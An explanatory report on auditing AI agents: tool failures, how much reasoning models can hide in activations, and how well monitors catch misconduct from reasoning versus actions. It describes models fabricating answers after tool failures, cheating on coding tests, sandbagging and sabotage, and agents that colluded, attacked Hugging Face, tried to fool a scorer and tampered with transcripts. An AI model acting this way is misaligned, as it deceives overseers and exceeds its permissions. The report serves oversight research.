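The answers alone suggest that none of the agents depends much on its crops. But CodeV usually reasoned differently after a bad crop and often changed its next step, for example by cropping again, while DeepEyes mostly carried on as before. CodeV's recovery from bad crops partly explains why more than nine in ten of its answers stayed the same, but an auditor still should not assume that the crop in the trace determined the answer.

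### Failures that look like success

An agent receives an error when a tool times out, but a tool that fails silently returns output in the expected format, so the agent may treat it as fact. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a real system in which a tool returned a stored error page and the agent turned it into a confident analysis. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of that system's silent failures.

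Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how much an error message reduces dishonest replies. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about fictional records, such as a bank balance, that it could get only from a tool, and made every tool return something unusable. None of the model's replies were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when the tool reported success and returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

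The researchers count a reply as dishonest if it gives a value the result doesn't support or gives a false reason for not answering. This includes replies that repeat the garbled or redacted text as if it were the answer. Some of these replies would probably do little harm, since few people would mistake "[REDACTED]" for a bank balance.

Across all failure types, 14.10% of replies were dishonest. Requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut this to 0.87%. An auditor can also search the trace for that statement. None of the nine agent frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

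Such rates depend partly on who labels the replies. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two language models agreed only moderately on how an agent had behaved (agreement score 0.58) but closely on whether its answer was right (0.91). The study also found that a second model could reduce fabrication by checking the agent's work against the tool outputs and telling it what to correct.

A wrong argument can also cause a silent failure, because the tool returns a correct result for the wrong question. Gurram changed one argument in the first call of a run before the tool ran, for example from London to Manchester. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no invalid ones, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong city and repeat the call.

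Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no call to corrupt. Its error rate was 94.9% before the alteration and 95.4% after it. A benchmark that treated such a small increase in errors as a sign of robustness would have given this model a good score for not using its tools.

Gurram also tested a simple monitor that withheld an answer after two tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks with a wrong answer, as judged by the crude word-matching check, fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered it to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from answering less often.

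With the stricter scoring, the monitor did no better than chance. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the same model without the monitor had got 100 of them wrong. A random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers, though some of this gap reflects variation between runs. The monitor also could not detect the altered arguments, because those calls ran normally and the tool's output did contain the temperature in Manchester. To catch that error, a monitor has to compare the arguments the tool received with the user's request.

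Panthi and Abdelfattah built a monitor that learns what normal results look like, such as that a price is always above zero. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves it in place and adds a note describing the problem and listing other tools the agent could try. On 80 tasks with planted silent failures, four models completed 28.1% on average with the notes and 10.9% without them. The improvement seems to have come from the list of tools, because a warning without it did not measurably help.

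In a separate check, the monitor caught 79.6% of silent failures and wrongly flagged 1.39% of normal results. Its detection rate fell to 46% for failures modelled on real incidents that its rules did not cover. Agents still failed most of the tasks with planted faults, so an auditor can't assume that a flagged result led to a successful repair.

### Right answers with weaker arguments

Even when a tool works properly and the answer depends on its output, the trace may not contain a good argument for the answer. Suppose an agent is asked for the largest whole number that cannot be made by adding 6s, 9s and 20s. A program that tries every number up to 1,000 finds the right answer, 43. An auditor can rerun the program and get 43 again, but the search does not rule out a number above 1,000 that cannot be made. A short argument can rule that out, because every number from 44 to 49 can be made,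 and adding 6s to those gives all the larger ones.

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this failure tool-induced myopia, in which the model relies on what the tool can compute instead of doing the reasoning the problem requires. They collected 1,679 competition maths problems for which a language model judged Python helpful but not sufficient, and gave 1,000 of them to seven models, with and without a Python interpreter.

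Besides accuracy, the researchers measured how many steps of a reference solution were missing from the model's solution. GPT-5 compared the two solutions to each problem and picked the one with fewer errors. A separate model, trained to judge mathematical steps, scored each step. These three measures of reasoning cover only problems with correct final answers.

| Without Python → with Python | Accuracy | Steps missing | Solution preferred | Step score |
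|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of seven models | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 52.4% → 47.6% | 76.7% → 71.1% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 56.0% → 44.0% | 57.5% → 50.2% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 49.0% → 50.9% | 73.6% → 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.9% → 57.8% |

On average, Python made the answers better and the reasoning modestly worse. The two models that gained the most accuracy are exceptions on one measure. GPT-5 slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with Python to those without it, and it clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with Python.

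The other measures have weaknesses. A valid solution that uses a different method from the reference solution is counted as missing steps, and the step scores are less reliable for long solutions. The models also solved more problems with Python, so their correct answers may include harder problems, which could explain part of the decline on both measures. GPT-5's comparison avoids this difference in difficulty because it pairs solutions to the same problem.

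With Python, the models made fewer arithmetic errors but more logic errors, unsupported assumptions and invalid choices of strategy. The reasoning gap generally grew with the number of tool calls, though harder problems probably prompt more calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found myopia in 54.3% of them. They chose these solutions for their warning signs, so the figure does not measure how common myopia is overall.

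The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. Telling it to treat code results only as hints improved its reasoning. GPT-5 judged these solutions better than the ordinary ones with Python 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model to prefer solutions with fuller reasoning worked better. GPT-5 judged the trained model's solutions better 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%.

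Code is usually an improvement for someone who needs only the number. An auditor who needs to know why the answer holds has to compare what the code showed with what the model concluded. If the code checks only some cases, as in the search up to 1,000, the auditor has to find the rest of the argument in the model's text or supply it.

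## How much computation can stay hidden inside the model

A tool call is good evidence of how an agent reached its answer only if the agent needed the call. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had computed 491 before it called its tool. But if a problem is too long to solve internally, the model has to write out the steps or hand them to a tool. An auditor therefore needs to know how much a model can compute without producing text.

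### Counting the steps between readable points

Korbak and colleagues argued that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify that argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

A network can be treated as a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate might add or multiply two numbers, or apply a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so adding four numbers has a depth of only 2. The circuit adds two pairs at once and then adds the two sums. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of log2 *n*, rounded up, so adding 8,192 numbers has a depth of only 13.

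Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add the products | Apply the activation function | Depth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues join the forward passes that produce an answer into one large circuit and mark some points in it as readable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that does not pass through a readable point. In a standard Transformer, every token is a readable point, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass, even if the model writes thousands of tokens.

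For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, they calculated these upper bounds by hand:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The true depths may be lower, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function and there is no practical way to find the shallowest one. The definition also limits the size of the circuit, because otherwise a lookup table with an answer for every possible input could replace the whole computation.

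Depth limits only work that has to happen in sequence. Shallow circuits can multiply, although most complexity theorists believe they cannot solve certain planning problems. The depth limit is therefore no reason to expect the working for 4,827 × 9,316 to appear in the trace. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network that could multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any intermediate steps.

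### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering whether training pushed it towards human language. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the latter idea into a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call a point "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

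- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there. This includes code, structured data and images as well as prose, so an ordinary tool call qualifies.
- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens with no human meaning.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data, such as encoded activations.

It follows that training must not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous internal values, which could turn them into a private code.

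The rule depends on how developers built the model, so a chain of thought still counts as readable if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can test legibility until after training. They also worry that requiring legibility would lead companies to train the reasoning to look clean, which could make it less faithful. That is sensible for a measure meant to guide which models companies build, but an auditor can't assume that a model with low depth writes legible reasoning.

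Some models feed a weighted mixture of several possible tokens into the next run instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these mixtures as readable, but Sheffield and colleagues do not. Over 1,000 steps, this choice changes the calculated depth of hidden computation about a thousandfold.

For a standard Transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation:

```
depth ≈ L × (4 × log2 d + log2 S + 17)
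```

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width (how many numbers represent each token) and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens:

```
60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160
```

Doubling the context adds only 60 to this figure, and doubling the width adds 240. Doubling the number of layers doubles it.

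For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives a depth of 1,976. This is close to the 1,954 that Sheffield and colleagues get from a detailed count, but less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues get for the same model. The estimates differ because Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful gates, so that one gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights and add the products. Depths are comparable only if they are calculated with the same method, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

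Ordinary scaling increases depth slowly. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that, if current trends in computing power continue, depth will double every three to four years.

### Designs that hide longer computations

A change of architecture can raise the depth much faster. For the 60-layer model, the same method gives:

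| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---:|
| Standard, with any amount of written reasoning | 5,160 |
| All 60 layers run twice before each token | 10,320 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 5,160,000 |
| Opaque memory that the model keeps reading and rewriting | No fixed limit |

A looped model runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built one that can repeat a block of layers as many times as the user wants (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). A looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, since 30 layers run twice are about as deep as 60 layers run once.

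In latent reasoning, the model does several steps of reasoning in its activations without writing text between them. Coconut, a method from Meta, feeds the network's final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so each step adds a whole forward pass to the depth of the hidden computation. Writing text alongside the latent steps doesn't reduce that depth, because the longest chain of computation can bypass the text.

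Opaque memory similarly extends hidden computation over longer periods. If an agent saves notes in text, each note interrupts the hidden computation, but if it saves activations, a later run can continue the computation and save the result for another run. The depth of the hidden computation then depends on how many times the agent has updated its memory, as well as on the size of the network.

Some looped models may do more hidden computation than they appear to. As it writes, a Transformer caches intermediate results from earlier tokens, and in an ordinary model each layer reads only results from lower layers. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth argument for CoT monitorability*, points out that one version of Geiping and colleagues' design breaks this rule. With ten loops and room in the cache for five, the sixth loop overwrites the result of the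 first. When the model processes the next token, its first loop can read what the sixth loop produced for the previous one. The chain of hidden computation then grows with every token, even if the tokens are meaningless filler.

A model can also do more hidden work while its opaque serial depth stays the same. Developers can train it to do, in one forward pass, several steps it previously wrote out, as Bai and colleagues did. A penalty on tool calls could have a similar effect.

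### What this means for tools

Sheffield and colleagues do not count a computer that the model uses through tool calls as part of the AI system. Suppose an agent has to simulate ten million steps, each dependent on the one before, with no shortcut. A standard 60-layer model cannot do this in one forward pass. If it writes a short Python loop instead, the computer runs the simulation and the agent's depth stays at 5,160, because the code and the result are both text.

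In a case like this, if the answer is right and the model wrote out no working, the tool almost certainly computed it, unless the model remembered the answer or guessed it. An auditor can't draw the same conclusion from a correct multiplication.

Work that adds no opaque depth can still be invisible to an auditor if the harness deletes the code and its output, because deleting them doesn't change the depth.

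If a tool runs another model, that model's hidden depth counts too. When two models exchange only text, each message interrupts the chain of hidden computation, so the pair's depth is the larger of the two depths, not their sum. If the 60-layer agent sends a question to a model that reasons in 1,000 latent steps, the pair has a depth in the millions.

The definition does not settle whether to count that second model. It includes a group of communicating agents in the AI system but excludes a computer behind a tool call, and a model behind a tool call fits both descriptions. A company could report a low depth for its agent by leaving out the models the agent calls. An auditor should count them, because their reasoning contributes to the answer.

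Agents that exchange activations instead of text pose another problem. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that agents could communicate by sharing parts of their caches, and that this might add little depth. It asks companies to disclose whether their agents do this and to have outsiders verify the depths they report.

### How much models do without writing

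Because a depth of 5,160 gates does not correspond to a particular kind of task, other researchers measure what models can do when they have to answer immediately. They test a model on tasks that take people different lengths of time, fit a curve to its success rate, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the model's no-reasoning time horizon.

The human completion times are often rough estimates. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical competitor would need for each maths problem. Gould and colleagues used a much broader set of tasks in *Think Fast* (June 2026). They estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with a confidence interval from under one minute to 62 minutes, and predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

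OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months later. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), a follow-up to *Think Fast*, puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, but its gains varied widely:

| Benchmark, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
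| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The improvement is clearer than the exact length of the horizon. Astra got nearly everything right on ten benchmarks, so there were too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. Fitting the curve to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of longer tasks, all of which Astra is assumed to fail, gives 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks that are too easy gives 9 minutes.

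The length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time depends much less on the imaginary tasks, at about 60 seconds without them and 90 with them. This figure might be more useful for deciding whether Astra could reliably do a job out of sight. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also imperfect, because Astra received a more forceful instruction to answer at once and had one attempt per question instead of eight.

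A horizon of 20 minutes doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person can in 20 minutes of thought. In an informal test, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport, and Subramani described the city in increasingly indirect ways:

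| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani thinks a person who knew all the facts could answer in under two minutes. Astra's accuracy still fell sharply as the chain grew longer, as we would expect from the depth argument. These are a few of 24 prompts, which Subramani picked because they were instructive, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one.

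### Why depth does not predict ability

Astra's results are hard to explain by depth alone. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes news reports that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, he said the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

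Baert tested several OpenAI models on long chains of simple arithmetic without letting them write out their reasoning. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as long as GPT-4. Some of this came from statistical shortcuts that let it predict the result without doing every step. On versions designed to prevent these shortcuts, Astra still beat the other models by a factor of about three.

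Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier leading models, if those were shallower than GPT-4. The extra depth might explain much of the gap with Sol, but not a sevenfold gap with GPT-4. Better training could explain some of the rest. Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. Baert notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how Astra's cache works or whether its figure covers one token or a whole answer.

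Raschka, who writes about language model design, argues that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, so a larger model would have the same effect. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

A circuit can be deep without doing any reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. By Redwood's method, this adds 12,200 to the model's depth, more than twice the total for the 60-layer example. Yet the operation has no learned parameters and could not hide a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

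The measure also misses work done in parallel. In the follow-up to *Think Fast*, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition maths question. Astra's score rose by 12.4 points, even though the numbers were irrelevant to the problem. This is probably because the network computes activations for every token, so filler lets it do more computation. The measure's formula adds almost nothing for the longer text. Filler didn't help on every benchmark, and it lowered the score on one about strategic behaviour. To capture parallel work, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation that one or more models can do without exchanging readable text.

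Finally, a readable point in a computation doesn't always explain the steps around it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that revises a whole draft at once. If the answer changes from 8 in one draft to 7 in the next, a reader can see the change but not the reason for it. The same problem arises when a trace contains the number a tool returned but not the code that produced it.

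## What monitors detect from actions, from reasoning and from both

When a model does more of its work in its activations, a monitor has less to read besides the tool calls. Researchers can test whether the calls are enough by showing the same runs to several monitors and hiding part of the record from some of them. An action-only monitor sees the task, the tool calls, their results and the final answer. A reasoning-only monitor sees the task and the chain of thought, and a full-context monitor sees all of this.

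### What actions leave out

In an early comparison reported in March 2025, OpenAI researchers used one model to monitor another that had learned in training to cheat on coding tasks, for example by making a program exit before any test could fail. The monitor looked for two common forms of this cheating. On average, it caught 95% of cases when it could read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions.

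An agent's reasoning often shows why it took an action. The agent that left refunds out of its revenue total could have misread the request or been trying to make the month look better. A monitor that looks for mistakes can flag the code in either case, but detecting dishonesty requires some evidence of the motive, which the code doesn't contain.

A motive may appear in a reasoning model's chain of thought partly because developers usually score the model's answers and actions but not the chain of thought. If a model loses reward whenever its answer admits to cheating, training removes the admission from the answer but puts no direct pressure on the reasoning.

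OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for many severe kinds of misconduct, highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for an action-only monitor to flag. But if a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its actions may look just like those of a model that can't do any better.

### When a motive has to appear in the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons for reading a model's chain of thought, and both require the text to stay in language that people can follow. First, a model may be unable to work out a harmful plan with many steps without writing, but this applies only if the misconduct is hard enough and the model's opaque serial depth stays low. Second, models tend to write out reasoning that they could have done internally, but further training could change that habit.

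Even when a model needs its written reasoning, the text can leave out something that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with four open models on tasks that included difficult medical diagnoses. They compared how often a model gave the correct diagnosis when the case included a certain fact, such as the patient's sex, and when it did not:

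```
minimum share influenced = (rate with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact
```

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time with the fact and 30% without it. Then the fact must have influenced at least a quarter of the correct diagnoses the model makes with it, and the reasoning should mention its influence at least that often.

The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the same answer without it. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that met this condition, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

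A model may need written reasoning for one part of a task but not for another. For example, it might have to convert laboratory values in writing but could take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible if handling it takes many forward passes in a row, but they did not test this. If they are right, a monitor is more likely to read about a long plan than about a bias in a single decision.

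### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. It is useful to a monitor if it helps the monitor detect its target. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one property does not establish the other.

The researchers first had DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, look for security flaws in code. They used a probe to find a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, then removed that direction. The model's verdict changed on 15 of 59 tasks, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning reflected something that affected the verdict.

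Three OpenAI models then judged the analyses as a jury. They could read the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but their rating matched the human rating only 42% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the most common rating. Across the analyses from three models, the jury rejected only 4 of the 34 that people had judged incorrect. In one case it accepted a claim that hidden null characters would cause a buffer overflow, although all the functions involved stop at the first null character.

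In the other experiment, models answered factual questions with and without a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor therefore succeeded even though no one had shown that the reasoning was faithful. However, a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may not have helped the monitor.

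These experiments are small, but the distinction is sound and also applies to tool calls. The revenue agent's code faithfully shows how Python calculated its total, but a monitor without information about how the database stores refunds could read every line and still miss the error.

### Monitoring an agent that reasons partly in activations

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest direct test of whether visible tool calls can make up for hidden reasoning. The researchers adapted open Qwen3 models to switch between text and latent reasoning. The agent writes text until it produces a special marker, then reasons in latent steps, much as Coconut does. It returns to text to call Python or a search engine, write out some of its reasoning, and answer.

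During reinforcement learning, the 14B agent moved more of its reasoning into latent steps and used tools more. Nothing in the reward directly favoured latent steps, but it included a bonus for runs that used both Python and search. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents will use more tools simply because they reason latently.

The latent steps did affect the answers. When the researchers replaced them with latent steps from a different problem, the 14B agent's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 88.2% to 48.6%.

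Zou and colleagues then compared the hybrid agents with agents of the same size that reasoned only in text. They tested both on the 560 problems in MATH500 and two years of the AIME. The hybrid agents wrote 43% to 49% less text. The monitors could see this text, the tool calls and their results, but not the latent steps.

The monitors had to predict whether the agent's final answer was correct. The table gives their AUROC for ranking correct runs above incorrect ones:

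| Monitor and problems | Hybrid, 8B | Text only, 8B | Hybrid, 14B | Text only, 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH500 | 0.840 | 0.772 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, all 560 problems | 0.961 | 0.935 | 0.989 | 0.990 |

According to the paper's text, the scores are within 0.022 of each other, but three of the four differences in its table are larger, and all three favour the hybrid agents. In the fourth comparison, the hybrid agent is behind by 0.001.

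A language model also found the first visible error in 98% to 99% of the hybrid agents' failed runs, but Qi and colleagues' reviewers found the critical step in fewer than one in five failed programming runs. The maths traces are far shorter, at about 300 tokens of text each, and a calculation mistake is probably easier to recognise than a bad decision early in a long programming task.

These results are encouraging for catching wrong answers, but they may not carry over to misconduct. A monitor can check a maths answer by solving the problem itself, and GPT-5.6 Luna is capable enough to do this often. GPT-4o-mini had to rely more on the trace, so its scores are more informative. A monitor has no equivalent way to work out an agent's motive. The tests also gave the agents no reason to conceal anything.

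The researchers also designed the visible text to be informative. To prepare the training examples, they had language models choose which steps to make latent, keeping in text the tool calls and other steps a reviewer would need. Another model then read only the visible part and restored any step essential for following the agent's decisions. An agent trained purely for speed or accuracy might produce much less informative text.

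The hidden steps were close to ordinary text. Replacing each one with the nearest token in the model's vocabulary lowered the 14B agent's accuracy by only one point, so a company with access to the activations could probably read much of this reasoning. Other forms of latent reasoning may be harder to translate into text.

Finally, the hybrid and text-only agents made different mistakes. If the hybrid agents' wrong answers were more obvious, monitors would have a higher AUROC on those agents even if their traces were no more informative. A better test would plant the same misconduct in both kinds of agent and have the monitors look for it.

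### Newer models leave less reasoning to read

GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier OpenAI models. To measure how this affects oversight, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol act as a monitor and answer questions about Astra's runs. Some questions were about what had influenced an answer, such as a hint in the prompt. Others were about the steps Astra had taken, or whether it had cheated on a coding task.

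The score is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating runs and doesn't flag 80% of honest runs scores 0.72, while one that flags every run scores 0.

Astra's runs were harder to monitor than Sol's from reasoning alone and from the full record, but easier from actions alone. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

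The drop came mostly from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, and more often almost nothing, rather than from unreadable text. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In two others, one about health questions and one about destructive actions, Astra still scored lower even when it wrote more. In those two tests, it gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the influence OpenAI was testing.

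The improvement in action-only monitoring is less reassuring than it sounds. In two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in a test where both models leaked the same confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. In two other tests, much of the difference in scores came from the monitor misjudging Sol's runs. A future model could lose these advantages without becoming more dangerous in other ways.

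When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage without being noticed, monitors that could see its actions were much better at detecting the sabotage than monitors that read only its reasoning. If a model writes no reasoning, a full-context monitor can see only its actions, so the quality of the tool records matters more as models write less reasoning.

Serious misconduct is rare in ordinary use, which makes false alarms a practical problem. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. Suppose 50 out of 50,000 runs involve real misconduct. A monitor that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would score 0.89 by OpenAI's measure, but it would raise about 500 false alarms along with 45 true ones, and someone would have to review them all.

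Other companies have also found their models harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, though it found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

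All three companies now publish some comparison of monitoring with and without the reasoning. They use different tasks and measures, so the figures can't show whose agents are easiest to monitor from actions. Davies and Bearman want every developer to report the gain from reading the reasoning, measured in the three ways OpenAI uses. The separate scores also matter, because a smaller gain could mean that the reasoning has become less informative, that action-only monitoring has improved, or both, as seems to have happened with Astra.

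### Reconstructing an incident from its records

Investigators can use the same records after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated through an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Two of the researchers were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research.

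They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and original chains of thought. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, to which they gave preliminary answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An internal research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What were their instructions? | To complete security tasks using only a specified vulnerability |
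| What did they do, and in what order? | A day-by-day sequence with approximate times |
| Did they work together? | Yes, about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack |
| What was their reasoning? | They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, at least 20% showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts |
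| Did the test contribute? | Yes, many of its tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat |

Actions and messages provided much of the evidence about who had done what. To check one set of records against the other, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They found that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

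The agents' reasoning was more important for understanding their motive. From the actions alone, an investigator might have assumed that the agents were looking for the test answers. Their reasoning suggested that they cared more about the scorer, and that they knew the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. It also showed that much of their behaviour came from a belief that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task, although OpenAI had set up no such check.

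Some of this evidence also appeared in the agents' actions, because they explained their plans to one another on the board. An agent working alone would have had nobody to explain its plans to, so its actions would probably have revealed less.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents tampered with some of their tool calls, so the recorded command or output was not the real one. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". If an agent can alter what the harness's log records, checking its account against that log no longer reliably detects fabricated calls.

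All the tampering METR found was small-scale and easy to spot, and the steps the agents took to set it up were still visible. The researchers saw no sign of subtler tampering but could not rule it out. Many transcripts had gaps, some because a container had been reset, though the researchers believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI analysts. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One wrote a misleading summary that did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. METR found no specific case of the analysts lying, but was not confident it would have noticed. Its conclusions about motive are therefore less certain than its count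 of who posted on the board.

According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents' activity if it had been running. OpenAI now monitors the full record whenever Astra uses tools, including during tests and training.

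## When a call is worth making only so that others can check it

An agent that can already multiply 4,827 by 9,316 gains no accuracy by doing it in Python, but the call leaves a record that can help someone else notice when the agent is wrong. The basic decision rule leaves out this benefit, so under that rule the call is a waste.

### The case for calling only when necessary

In their position paper, Wang and colleagues accept a tool call only when it is "epistemically necessary", meaning the agent cannot do the task reliably without outside interaction.

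Some of their reasons are practical. An unneeded call adds delay and makes the agent depend on outside systems. But their main argument is that when a tool reliably supplies right answers, the model gets its reward without reasoning, so training does little to improve its reasoning.

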